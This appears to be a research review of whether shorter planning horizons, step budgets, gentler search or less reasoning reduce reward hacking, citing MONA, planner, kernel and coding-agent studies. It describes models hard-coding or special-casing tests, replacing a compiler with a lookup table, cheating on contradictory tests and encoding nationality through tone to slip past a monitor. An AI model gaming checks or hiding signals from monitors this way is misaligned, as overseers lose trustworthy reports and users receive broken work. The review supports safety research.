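A restriction may prevent reward hacking without stopping the agent from attempting it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent models 20 difficult bugs from large software projects. Gui had blocked the network, made the files read-only and removed every trace of the later fixes, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still searched for one, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some of these searches, such as listing installed packages, may have been innocent. But if most were attempts to find the answer, the models would probably have used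 it if they had found it in a less carefully sealed environment.

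## Does planning less far ahead reduce reward hacking?

Shortening the horizon in training prevented multi-step exploits in three small experiments, as long as the feedback on each step did not depend on what happened later. There is less evidence about planners, which simulate possible futures before each action. Searching harder against a faulty score can do great damage, but few experiments have varied how far ahead a planner looks.

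Three different limits can all be described as planning less far ahead:

| Limit | What it shortens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training horizon | How many later rewards count towards reinforcing an action | Reinforcing each action for its own reward only |
| Search depth | How many steps a planner simulates before it acts | Looking 5 steps ahead instead of 20 |
| Task length | How many actions the system takes in total | Ending a task after 50 actions |

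How far ahead an agent plans is separate from how long its task is. A robot can look 20 steps ahead and still act 200 times, and an agent trained one step at a time can finish a long task if training rewarded each step for being useful later. Thaman's chains of tasks varied only the task length.

### Training each step on its own

In some exploits, an early step earns nothing by itself but makes a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that removes the incentive for such steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method works like this:

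1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
3. Training reinforces the action according to its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval.
4. Rewards from later steps reinforce only the later actions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit the first action with all the rewards that followed it.

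In one of the paper's experiments, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program, which earns reward for passing those tests. Another model rates the tests for correctness but ignores how much they cover, so the first model can make its second step easy by writing trivial tests. The rating counts a tenth as much as the program's score. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests are both rated 0.9, and that the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The reward that reinforces the test-writing step is then:

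| Tests | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them, even though the overseer never notices that they are trivial.

### Three experiments with the same feedback

Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning exactly the same feedback on each step, so the comparison isolates the training horizon.

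In the programming experiment, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with ordinary training and ten times with MONA. The models given ordinary training learned to cheat. Given a problem about removing repeated items from a list, one wrote tests that checked only the empty list, then a program that always returned an empty list. Ordinary training reached a higher proxy reward, but MONA did better on hidden, high-quality tests. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer. Without that instruction, it already solved these problems too well for training to improve it.

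In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The model received 1 for making the rewarded decision and −1 for making the other one, so it could average at most 0.4 if it ignored nationality.

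The ordinarily trained model scored above that ceiling while almost never triggering a monitor for mentions of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 described the finances as healthy, while its summary for an otherwise identical English applicant described the margin as extremely low. Changing the nationality on applications greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but did not affect the score of the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

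The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns a point, but the designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The exploit is to block the camera with a box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these rates from the original experiment's published data:

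| Training | Exploited the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

This confirms the published figures but isn't an independent rerun. One of the three ordinary runs in the original experiment never learned to hack, so the contrast is a little less certain than the percentages make it look.

The grid was small enough for Farquhar and colleagues to try every training horizon from 1 to 50 steps. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When they changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons remained safe. The longest safe horizon therefore depends on how many steps the exploit takes, which developers usually won't know.

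MONA also removed hacking from an agent that began by exploiting the camera every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the exploit. This took about as many training steps as learning the task from scratch. With the same feedback, MONA also reached more true reward in all three settings, so it improves the trade-off rather than just delaying the hacking.

### What MONA costs and what it misses

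MONA can reinforce a plan only if the overseer sees the value of each step in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. The researchers therefore don't recommend the method for current systems, whose exploits developers can still mostly detect and patch.

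The quality of the approval matters too. In the grid, random noise in the approval made one-step agents fail more often, and they needed a longer horizon to do well. Heath replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other hacking. The best run never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs used at most 3,072 training steps, a tiny fraction of the original training, and mostly a single random seed. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with learned approval.

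MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still read its own tests in the second step and hard-code their answers. Developers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

The approval must also be independent of real outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, had it make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The trained model soon learned to signal nationality through tone again, because this changed the frozen copy's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the future reward of the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. This is reassuring if the reward is perfect, but if it is flawed, the policy that earns the most reward may be one that exploits the flaw.

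Shortening the horizon doesn't always help, even in theory. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two possible first actions, each followed by a fixed series of rewards:

| First action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Down | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts one reward or all three goes up, while an agent that counts two goes down and gets the worse total. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could begin a long exploit by accident if the first steps paid off immediately. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less likely than an agent finding the exploit by optimising for it.

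### Discounting later rewards

A more gradual way to shorten the horizon is to multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value if γ is 0.99, 35% if γ is 0.9, and 0.1% if γ is 0.5.

Karwowski and colleagues used discount factors of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 in their main experiment, but too many other settings varied at the same time to isolate the effect. In a follow-up on small random environments, they drew the discount factor γ at random between 0 and 1 and changed nothing else. On their fitted line, the average drop in true reward rises from 0.3% of its full range when γ is near 0 to 1.0% when γ is near 1. The trend is statistically clear but very weak. Its correlation is 0.07, so the discount factor explains less than 1% of the variation.

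The paper also applies the same discount factor to the true reward, so the short-sighted agents only had to meet a short-term goal. The result therefore doesn't show that discounting helps when designers care about the long term.

### Planners that search against a learned score

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested how much damage a planner can do with a learned reward. Their simulated robots used a common planning method called model predictive path integral control. Before each action, the planner does the following:

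1. It takes the next 20 steps that an imitation policy would follow and makes 256 noisy variations.
2. It simulates each variation, and a learned scorer rates the result.
3. It averages the plans, giving each a weight proportional to exp(score/λ). A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring plan.
4. The robot takes the first action of the averaged plan, and the process starts again.

The scorers were small neural networks trained on comparisons of short clips. The planner used an accurate simulator in the main experiments, so learned physics could not be the source of the errors. The table compares gentle search (λ = 3) with hard search (λ = 0.01), and shows the average true reward per episode:

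| Task and source of comparisons | Imitation policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

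In the worst case, a drawer-opening task, hard search cut true reward by 76% and failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, although the imitation policy opened it every time. But on a window-opening task, hard search raised true reward from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. More data helped in some cases. With 2,000 synthetic comparisons, hard search scored 948 on the drawer task but still fell sharply on the plate task, to 319.

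The hopping robot did badly under hard search even with the true reward. In most runs it fell over before the episode ended, because the 20-step plans were too short to show the fall coming.

### Why search finds the scorer's errors

When a planner compares 256 variations of one plan, they may differ very little in true quality, so the top score often goes to the variation whose quality the planner overestimates most.

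Ordinary accuracy checks can miss this. The scorer trained on 500 synthetic drawer comparisons ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true reward. The scorer trained on human comparisons ranked 97% of held-out pairs correctly, yet gave the worst results. The person had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 by true reward instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they left out the 55 close pairs. A planner needs a scorer that can rank nearly identical plans, which are the hardest for people to compare.

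Replanning can make the problem worse because each action may bring the robot closer to situations that the scorer overrates, and the next search starts from there. In one recorded run, the robot's arm moved to a corner that the training data didn't cover and stayed there because the scorer rated it highly.

Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on the damage at each decision. As with the χ² penalties described earlier, errors can inflate the average score by at most their standard deviation times √χ², so

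true gain ≥ gain in score − σₑ · √χ²

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from equal weighting. Choosing the single best of 256 plans makes √χ² about 16, while weighting the top 64 equally makes it only 1.7.

For example, suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and σₑ is 0.5. The best plan scores about 2.8 above the mean, but its true quality could be as much as 5.2 below it. The top 64 plans average only 1.3 above the mean, but their average true quality must be at least 0.4 above it. Like a quantiliser, the milder rule gives up some possible gain for a much better worst case.

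Bakshi and Bose used this bound to set the strength of search automatically. They estimated σₑ by taking 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and measuring how often the scorer ranked the one with the higher true reward first. The resulting planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86–94% of the imitation policy's reward. When the scorer was trained on human comparisons, the method turned search off entirely. Setting the strength this way made search much safer, but running the imitation policy alone still did better on these two tasks.

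Gentler search also seems to delay reward hacking rather than improve the trade-off. Within each task, true reward followed roughly one curve as the planner moved away from equal weighting, and that curve had the same form as Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n. A different weighting rule gave similar true reward at the same distance from equal weighting. Improving the scorer helped more. When Bakshi and Bose took half of the 500 drawer comparisons from the planner's own runs, hard search scored 834 instead of 504.

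### Does looking further ahead make it worse?

Bakshi and Bose varied how hard the planner searched but kept the depth at 20 steps in their main experiments. They mention trying other depths but report only that hard search still lost true reward. Khattar and colleagues also varied the number of candidate actions but always simulated five steps.

Deep search is likely to cause trouble when the planner also relies on a learned *world model*, which predicts what each action will do. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each predicted step has a 1% chance of going wrong. The chance that a prediction has gone wrong by step t is at most about t%. Over a whole plan, the error in total reward can reach 2% of the maximum for a 5-step plan and 9.5% for a 20-step plan. A deeper search therefore gives the planner larger errors to exploit, though it also lets it find real consequences that a shallow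 search would miss.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends Skalse and colleagues' theory of reward hacking to world models. It calls a world model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies guarantees that the problem can be avoided for reward functions, but not for world models. Under a looser definition of exploitation, however, a planner can avoid it by planning no further ahead than a safe horizon.

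*HaM-World* (2026) tested depth most directly, changing only the planning horizon of an already trained system. The best horizon on four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's normal horizon of 6. Capping depth would have helped on those three tasks, but perhaps not by preventing exploitation. The system simulated the same number of plans at every horizon, and good long plans are harder to find than good short ones.

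*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes between missing a good plan and choosing one that the model overrates. A low success rate can't show which of these happened.

Experiments on search budgets show that failing to find good plans is often the bigger problem. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a wider search raised success from 12.5% to 67.4% on a task called Push-T, with the same world model and scoring rule. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), searching ten times as many candidates made no difference on three difficult tasks, where the planner had 0 successes in 60 attempts either way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Planning Is Enough?* that much smaller budgets often performed about as well as the full one, so a cap may reduce performance only slightly even where it prevents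 no hacking.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that learned to improve its own plans. Extra rounds of improvement helped up to the eighth and then made no noticeable difference. Because the planner trained inside a fixed world model, it could learn to exploit the model's errors. Further training of the model reduced this exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

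Planners can also fail on distant goals for a reason that a shorter horizon wouldn't fix. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner often failed to reach distant goals because its score did not reflect how many steps away they were. With a learned score that did, it succeeded 98% of the time on both near and distant goals. But with a less accurate world model, it succeeded only 34% of the time using the learned score, compared with 70% using a simpler one, because the model's predictions had drifted away from the kind of states the learned score was trained on.

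No study has yet directly tested whether deeper search causes more reward hacking. Such a test would vary only the search depth, use enough samples to search longer plans as thoroughly as shorter ones, and record both predicted and true reward. If predicted reward rose with depth while true reward fell, the planner would be exploiting errors in the predicted reward. If both fell, the planner would more likely be failing to find good plans.

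## Do smaller step budgets reduce reward hacking in coding agents?

A coding agent usually writes a program, tests it and revises it over several rounds, and developers can cap the number of rounds. In the most direct test of such a cap, agents hacked much less after 10 rounds than after 100. But they still hacked a lot after 10 rounds, and some exploits appear on the first attempt. A very small budget can also give an agent enough rounds to find a shortcut but too few to solve the task honestly.

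### From ten steps to a hundred

The test comes from an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues included as an appendix to SpecBench. They gave agents 43 tasks from KernelBench. In each task, the agent had to write a faster GPU kernel, a small program that runs one neural network operation on a graphics chip. The proxy reward was the kernel's speed when run on its own, and the true reward was how fast a whole model trained using it. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each took 100 steps per task, in three runs. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran faster than the original on its own but didn't speed up training.

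A kernel can do best on the isolated test by leaving out something that training needs. For example, it might turn off gradient calculation or handle only the input sizes in the test.

The reported figure rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Zhao and colleagues describe this figure in two ways. In one place it is the percentage of reward hacking, and in another it is the share of tasks with a proxy gain minus the share with a real gain. The second can be written as

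gap = (share with only a proxy gain) − (share with only a real gain)

The two descriptions agree only if no kernel speeds up training without also winning the isolated test. They may not agree, because the study's hacking rates for complete runs average 78.5% across the three models, well above 57.8%. If both numbers describe the same runs, about a fifth of the kernels helped in training but not in isolation, which seems high. Hacking clearly increased with more steps, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

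Even a large increase in hacking would not prove that stopping early gives better kernels. Early in a run, many tasks have no gain of either kind, so few can count as hacked. Suppose that proxy gains spread from 35% of tasks to 75% during a run, and that three-quarters of those gains fail in training at both points. Hacking then rises from 26% to 56%, much as in the study, but real gains also rise, from 9% to 19%. In this example, stopping at step 10 would roughly halve both. Zhao and colleagues suspect instead that early steps capture most of the real gains and later steps increasingly select exploits. The study's hacking figures are consistent with both their explanation and the example, in which the share of gains that fail stays constant.

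Some legitimate kernels probably count as hacks too. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, making it 1.5 times as fast shortens training by only 0.7%, which ordinary variation in timing could hide.

A cap of ten steps would still have left a figure of about a quarter, and some exploits need no search. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write each kernel in a single turn, without feedback, and kept the fastest passing attempt out of five. One task was to speed up ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the same shape as in the test. The standard test used no negative numbers, so the unchanged input was the correct answer and the kernel appeared to be 374 times faster.

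Zhang and colleagues added tests with negative, larger and smaller inputs, which exposed failures on 11.6% of problems, though some may have been ordinary numerical bugs. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times under the stricter evaluation. Most of that fall came from comparing its kernels with a faster, more realistic version of the original code, so it does not measure hacking.

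### Asking the agent to review its own work

Zhao and colleagues also kept the budget at 100 steps and asked agents to review their edits and scores for signs that they were exploiting the benchmark. If an agent found any, its later prompts included a warning. The researchers tested this on the kernels and on ten programming-contest problems, where agents saw their scores on only some of the test cases. The table shows hacking rates averaged over the three models.

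| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernels | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, chosen at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Chance may explain much of the benefit of reviewing 15% of steps, since reviewing 10% or 20% did not help and there is no obvious reason for the difference. Reviewing every new best score cut hacking by 19 points on the kernels and raised it by 21 points on the contest problems. The review did not change the score that the search used to select programs, so an agent that recognised an exploit still had a reason to keep it.

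### Longer searches on larger programs

SpecBench extends the question to 30 whole programs, ranging from a data-format parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system (110,000 lines). The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) with three search methods. AIDE builds on the highest-scoring version so far and can branch into several lines of work. Linear keeps revising the latest version and returns the last one. Autoresearch also follows a single line of work but returns the version with the best visible score.

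More steps did not close the gap between visible and hidden scores. The average gap in the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout the search for every agent. For Codex and Claude Code, it started small and grew later. The gap at the 90th percentile, which reflects the worst runs, stayed high and often grew.

No search method was consistently safer. Codex had its highest hidden scores with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, but OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three. A method that works well with one agent may therefore not suit another.

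The growing gap is ambiguous for the same reason as the kernel figures. A program that doesn't work fails both sets of tests and has no gap, so a small budget can produce a small gap by stopping the agent before anything works. A cap would have helped only if the hidden score fell as the search continued.

The score on tests the search never used did fall in the compiler run described at the start, from 43% for the genuine compiler to zero for the lookup table that replaced it. Stopping at the genuine compiler would have avoided that loss, but the visible score was still rising, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop. With a few of the unused tests, the developer could have spotted the problem and seen which version to keep, and so could have let the search run to the end without losing the genuine compiler.

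The gap was also larger on larger programs. At the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, or about 50 points between the smallest task and the largest. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of possible feature interactions, which grows much faster than the number of visible tests. The time limits may also explain it. Each step timed out after ten minutes, or twenty for compilers, and a tree search typically finished in two to four hours. That may be enough for a parser but far too little for an operating system. If so, the trend is partly due to budgets that were too small for the task, and cutting them further would widen the gap.

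### How much of the gap is exploitation?

Most of the gap on SpecBench seems to come from poor engineering. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare, and far more programs had features that didn't work together or missed unusual cases.

Separately from SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passed too many arguments to a function. The developers had tested it on a large set of valid programs, so no test had checked whether it rejected invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it looks more like an incomplete set of tests.

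The supervised compiler had a much smaller gap than AIDE's compilers, whose median gap was 55 points, even though it was a far larger project. This suggests that more work on a program need not widen the gap if people supervise the work and the tests are broad. However, the comparison is too generous to the supervised compiler, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the same set that its developers had used.

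SpecBench gives good reason to be cautious about passing test reports for large programs, whatever the cause of the gap. But the cause matters when choosing a step budget. A cap can stop an agent before it finds an exploit, but it can't improve a bad design, and extra steps might give the agent time to fix one. The compiler run is therefore better evidence for a cap than the average gap is.

### More optimisation with less hacking

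Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, report a case in which hacking fell as optimisation continued. Their system, AIDE², repeatedly rewrites the code of a research agent, which controls how the agent searches, what it remembers and which solution it returns. Each round works like this:

1. The research agent works on a fixed set of tasks, guided by public scores, until it has spent a fixed amount of money.
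2. It returns one solution per task, and the system grades these on private data that the agent never sees.
3. A second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their private grades, then writes a new version.
4. The new version replaces the current one only if its private grade is higher.

In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then tested some of the agents on GPU kernels, which had not been used in the selection. Every agent had 20 steps per task. A kernel counted as a hack if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation and either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there.

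| Agent | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 55% |
| After 47 rounds | 39% |
| After 85 rounds | 32% |
| The company's own agent, designed by people | 39% |

These percentages are based on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train. The original agent hacked in 21 of them and the last one in 12. The difference is about two standard errors if the combinations are independent, which they may not be if some share a kernel. The researchers repeated the whole process twice but report hacking rates only for agents from the first run.

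Separating public from private scores probably matters. In the SpecBench compiler run, the visible score guided the agent and decided which program won, so a program that exploited the score could win. In Srikanth and colleagues' system, a research agent gained nothing from exploiting the public score unless its solutions also did well on private data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on public scores, so selecting on those scores would have favoured them.

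Every agent had the same 20 steps in the hacking test, so this result is compatible with the finding about longer searches. It shows that a lot of optimisation can coincide with less hacking when the selection uses a better score.

Srikanth and colleagues can't say which changes to the agent reduced the hacking. The final agent reminds the model in every coding prompt that private data will decide its score, which might explain the reduction by itself. It also spreads its search over five strategies, whereas the original agent always developed its top-scoring program. If this helped, the improvement came partly from milder selection. A third change, a penalty on unusually high scores, never altered which program the agent chose on the other benchmarks, so it can't be responsible if it worked the same way here.

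The separation was also incomplete. One task's private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single one failed, and the final agent's code included a patch for this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair, which seems accurate. But if an agent's code can change how private scoring works, a later rewrite could use that to inflate the agent's score.

### Does less reasoning help?

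Developers can also limit how much a model reasons before it acts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests this in eight settings, three of which involve coding or a command line. In one, a sales assistant that is short of its quota can log an invalid sale. In another, a data-entry agent has to summarise an article that turns out to be missing, and can invent a summary that passes a simple format check.

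All six models with adjustable reasoning hacked more at high effort than at low. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reasoning budget was 16,000 tokens at high effort and 2,480 at low. The error bars overlapped for three of the six models. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, the chance of all six changing in the same direction would be about 1 in 32, so the effect is probably real but weak. It was strongest in OpenAI's models.

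The effect also depended on the task. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking. In the sales task, for instance, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more. Reasoning can help a model work out an exploit or give it a chance to reconsider one.

With reasoning turned off, both Claude models hacked at least as often as they did at any other effort level. Developers using these models therefore can't rely on switching reasoning off to extend the small improvement seen from high to low effort.

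Training a model to reason had a larger effect on hacking than letting it reason for longer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first, using reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model hacked more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. This is better evidence than Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models, because neither of those was trained from the other.

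### Can a tight budget make hacking worse?

Whether a cap prevents an exploit depends on which takes longer, the exploit or the honest solution. Suppose the honest solution takes eight steps. This is what an agent could finish under three budgets:

| Budget | If the exploit takes 2 steps | If the exploit takes 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Only the exploit | Neither |
| 20 steps | Both | Only the honest solution |
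| 100 steps | Both | Both |

The compiler's lookup table is closer to the right-hand column, because the search reached a partly working compiler first. In short coding tasks, agents often find exploits sooner. In the earlier log-searching task, o3 copied the answers using about a quarter of the tool calls that an honest solution needs.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured when three Claude models cheated on small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions. Each task allowed up to 30 turns. In an exploratory analysis of 55 cheats, the median came at turn 4. In 16 cases the agent wrote the cheat into its first version of the program, before running any tests. About a quarter of the cheats had happened by turn 3, so a three-turn cap would not have prevented them, and it would have left very little time for honest work.

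Ghosh also found that the number of failed tests in a row predicted cheating no better than chance. Agents read the tests, noticed the contradiction and wrote a special case for it, so they do not seem to have cheated because they ran out of honest attempts.

Limiting how often an agent can submit its work slightly reduces both cheating and the number of tasks it solves. On ImpossibleBench's tasks from real software projects, Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions with feedback, instead of one, raised the average cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. If one task in twenty were impossible, a limit of one submission would prevent 5 cheats and lose 57 passing solutions over 2,000 tasks. The limit would be worthwhile only if a cheat did more than eleven times as much harm as a passing solution did good.

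Real deadlines can stop agents from completing a task honestly. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) describes coding agents that had to write software tests within a time limit. With 60 seconds, only 10.5% of their Java tests and 5.5% of their Python tests ran. Far more ran with a longer limit, largely because agents had time to check and repair their work. But these figures concern unfinished work, so they don't show whether the agents that ran short of time also cheated more.

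*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) examined time pressure and shortcuts, but only by asking models what they would do in written dilemmas. Models answering as themselves chose the shortcut once in 700 answers, across time pressure and four other conditions. This low rate is not very reassuring, because the models' answers were a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 coding episodes where the tests contradicted the instructions.

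Ozer and Nti also tested two other kinds of pressure in the coding episodes. Among the three models that cheated in the main experiment, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it at 67%. This comparison was exploratory. The planned test combined both kinds of pressure and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The exploratory result fits poorly with Ghosh's, though the two studies used different models, and here the experimenters applied pressure in addition to any test failures the agent saw.

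Thaman's benchmark may be the closest thing to a test of tight budgets. Models exploited more on its harder tasks, where honest solutions took longer but the shortcuts did not, and Gui's models searched for existing answers mostly on the hardest problems. A smaller budget has a similar effect to a harder task, because an honest solution takes a larger share of the budget. A tight budget could therefore plausibly encourage shortcuts, but neither experiment varied the budget while keeping the tasks the same.

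Developers can also make the exploit take longer, so that a cap stops the agent before it finishes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports a training experiment in which a hint gave away the answer, either directly or as a sum that the model had to work out. With the direct hint, the model reached nearly full reward within a few training steps. The model took longer when the hint needed one, two or three stages of calculation, but it ended near full reward in every version. The extra work would therefore have helped only if training had stopped before the model learned to use the hint.

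If a budget has to be tight, giving agents an acceptable way to report unfinished work probably helps. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents to skip any task they could not do, hacking in the data-entry setting fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well on their programming problems. Ozer and Nti told agents that the instructions took priority over a contradicting test and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 episodes, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had cheated in all 120 of its earlier episodes. Those agents faced impossible tasks rather than a shortage of steps, so the same permission might work less well for an agent that runs out of steps.

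## When does a limit only postpone exploitation?

Most of the experiments so far tested a limit on one system at one stage of training. In practice, developers use a system many times, train it further, connect it to other systems and loosen the limit when nothing seems to go wrong. Each of these can bring back an exploit that the limit had kept rare. There is a theoretical argument that a limit of the right size has a lasting benefit, but it doesn't show how to find that size.

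### Small chances add up

Suppose a limit keeps an exploit down to 1% of uses. In 1,000 independent uses, the exploit will occur ten times on average, and the chance that it never occurs is about 1 in 23,000. After 69 uses, it is more likely than not to have happened at least once.

This matters little if each exploit does a small, separate harm. A coding assistant that hard-codes answers in 1% of its programs writes about ten bad programs in every thousand, so the limit does as much good after a year as on the first day. Repetition matters when a single exploit can do lasting damage, such as deleting the only copy of a database. To keep the chance of any such event in 1,000 uses to 1%, the rate per use has to be about 1 in 100,000.

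Milder selection can't achieve such a rate unless the reference policy already does. In the earlier example, the reference policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 outputs, and the proxy scores it highest. Best-of-10 returns the exploit in only 0.1% of uses. But 1,000 uses of best-of-10 draw 10,000 outputs in total, so the chance of returning the exploit at least once is 63%, the same as for a single best-of-10,000 choice. Even with no selection, the chance over 1,000 uses is about 10%.

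A KL limit on each answer has the same weakness. Raising the rate of this exploit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 takes as little as 0.036 nats per answer. The divergences of independent answers add up, so the total over 1,000 answers is 36 nats.

Real uses of a system are rarely independent. If an exploit works on only one task in a hundred, and the system always uses it there, a developer who never sets such tasks will never see it. Dependence makes exploitation worse when people or systems copy successful outputs. Developers often train new models on outputs that passed a test. In Countdown-Code, fewer than 200 cheating examples led to widespread hacking during later reinforcement learning.

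### Limits that start again with the next stage of training

When developers train a model in several stages, they often measure each stage's distance from the model the previous stage produced, so the limits multiply. If each stage can make any output at most ten times as likely, an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 can reach 1% after two stages and 100% after four.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a strict limit in one training stage can even make the next stage worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on general preference data at three strengths of KL constraint (β), then trained each version further with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The proxy reward was the average score from three small reward models, and the true reward was the share of problems answered correctly. To calculate a damage score, they measured each reward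 relative to its starting value and added up, over the second stage, how much more the proxy reward had grown than the true reward.

| β in the first stage | Damage score in the second stage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between β and damage, but the correlation comes from these three settings, with no repeated runs or error bars. Three random numbers would be in increasing order one time in six, so the paper's claim of statistical significance can't be right.

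Sahoo and colleagues propose that stricter training makes a model's answers less varied, confining them to a narrow region where the reward models disagree and reinforcement learning quickly finds their errors. Their measurements support only part of this. Disagreement rose with β, but mostly between the two lower settings, while the damage rose mostly between the two higher ones. The three models' outputs were almost equally random before the second stage, and the strictest model's became slightly more random during it. The paper's proof also shows randomness rising with β, which contradicts the claim it is meant to support.

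The damage score is doubtful too. For most of the second stage the gap was negative, which by the paper's definition means true reward had grown more than proxy reward. In the least strict run the gap reached about minus three million. The formula divides by the starting value plus a tiny constant, so it would give that number if the measured accuracy was zero at the start and about 36% later. If this is what happened, any later evaluation with even one correct answer would have counted as no damage, and the low score of 31.1 would mean very little.

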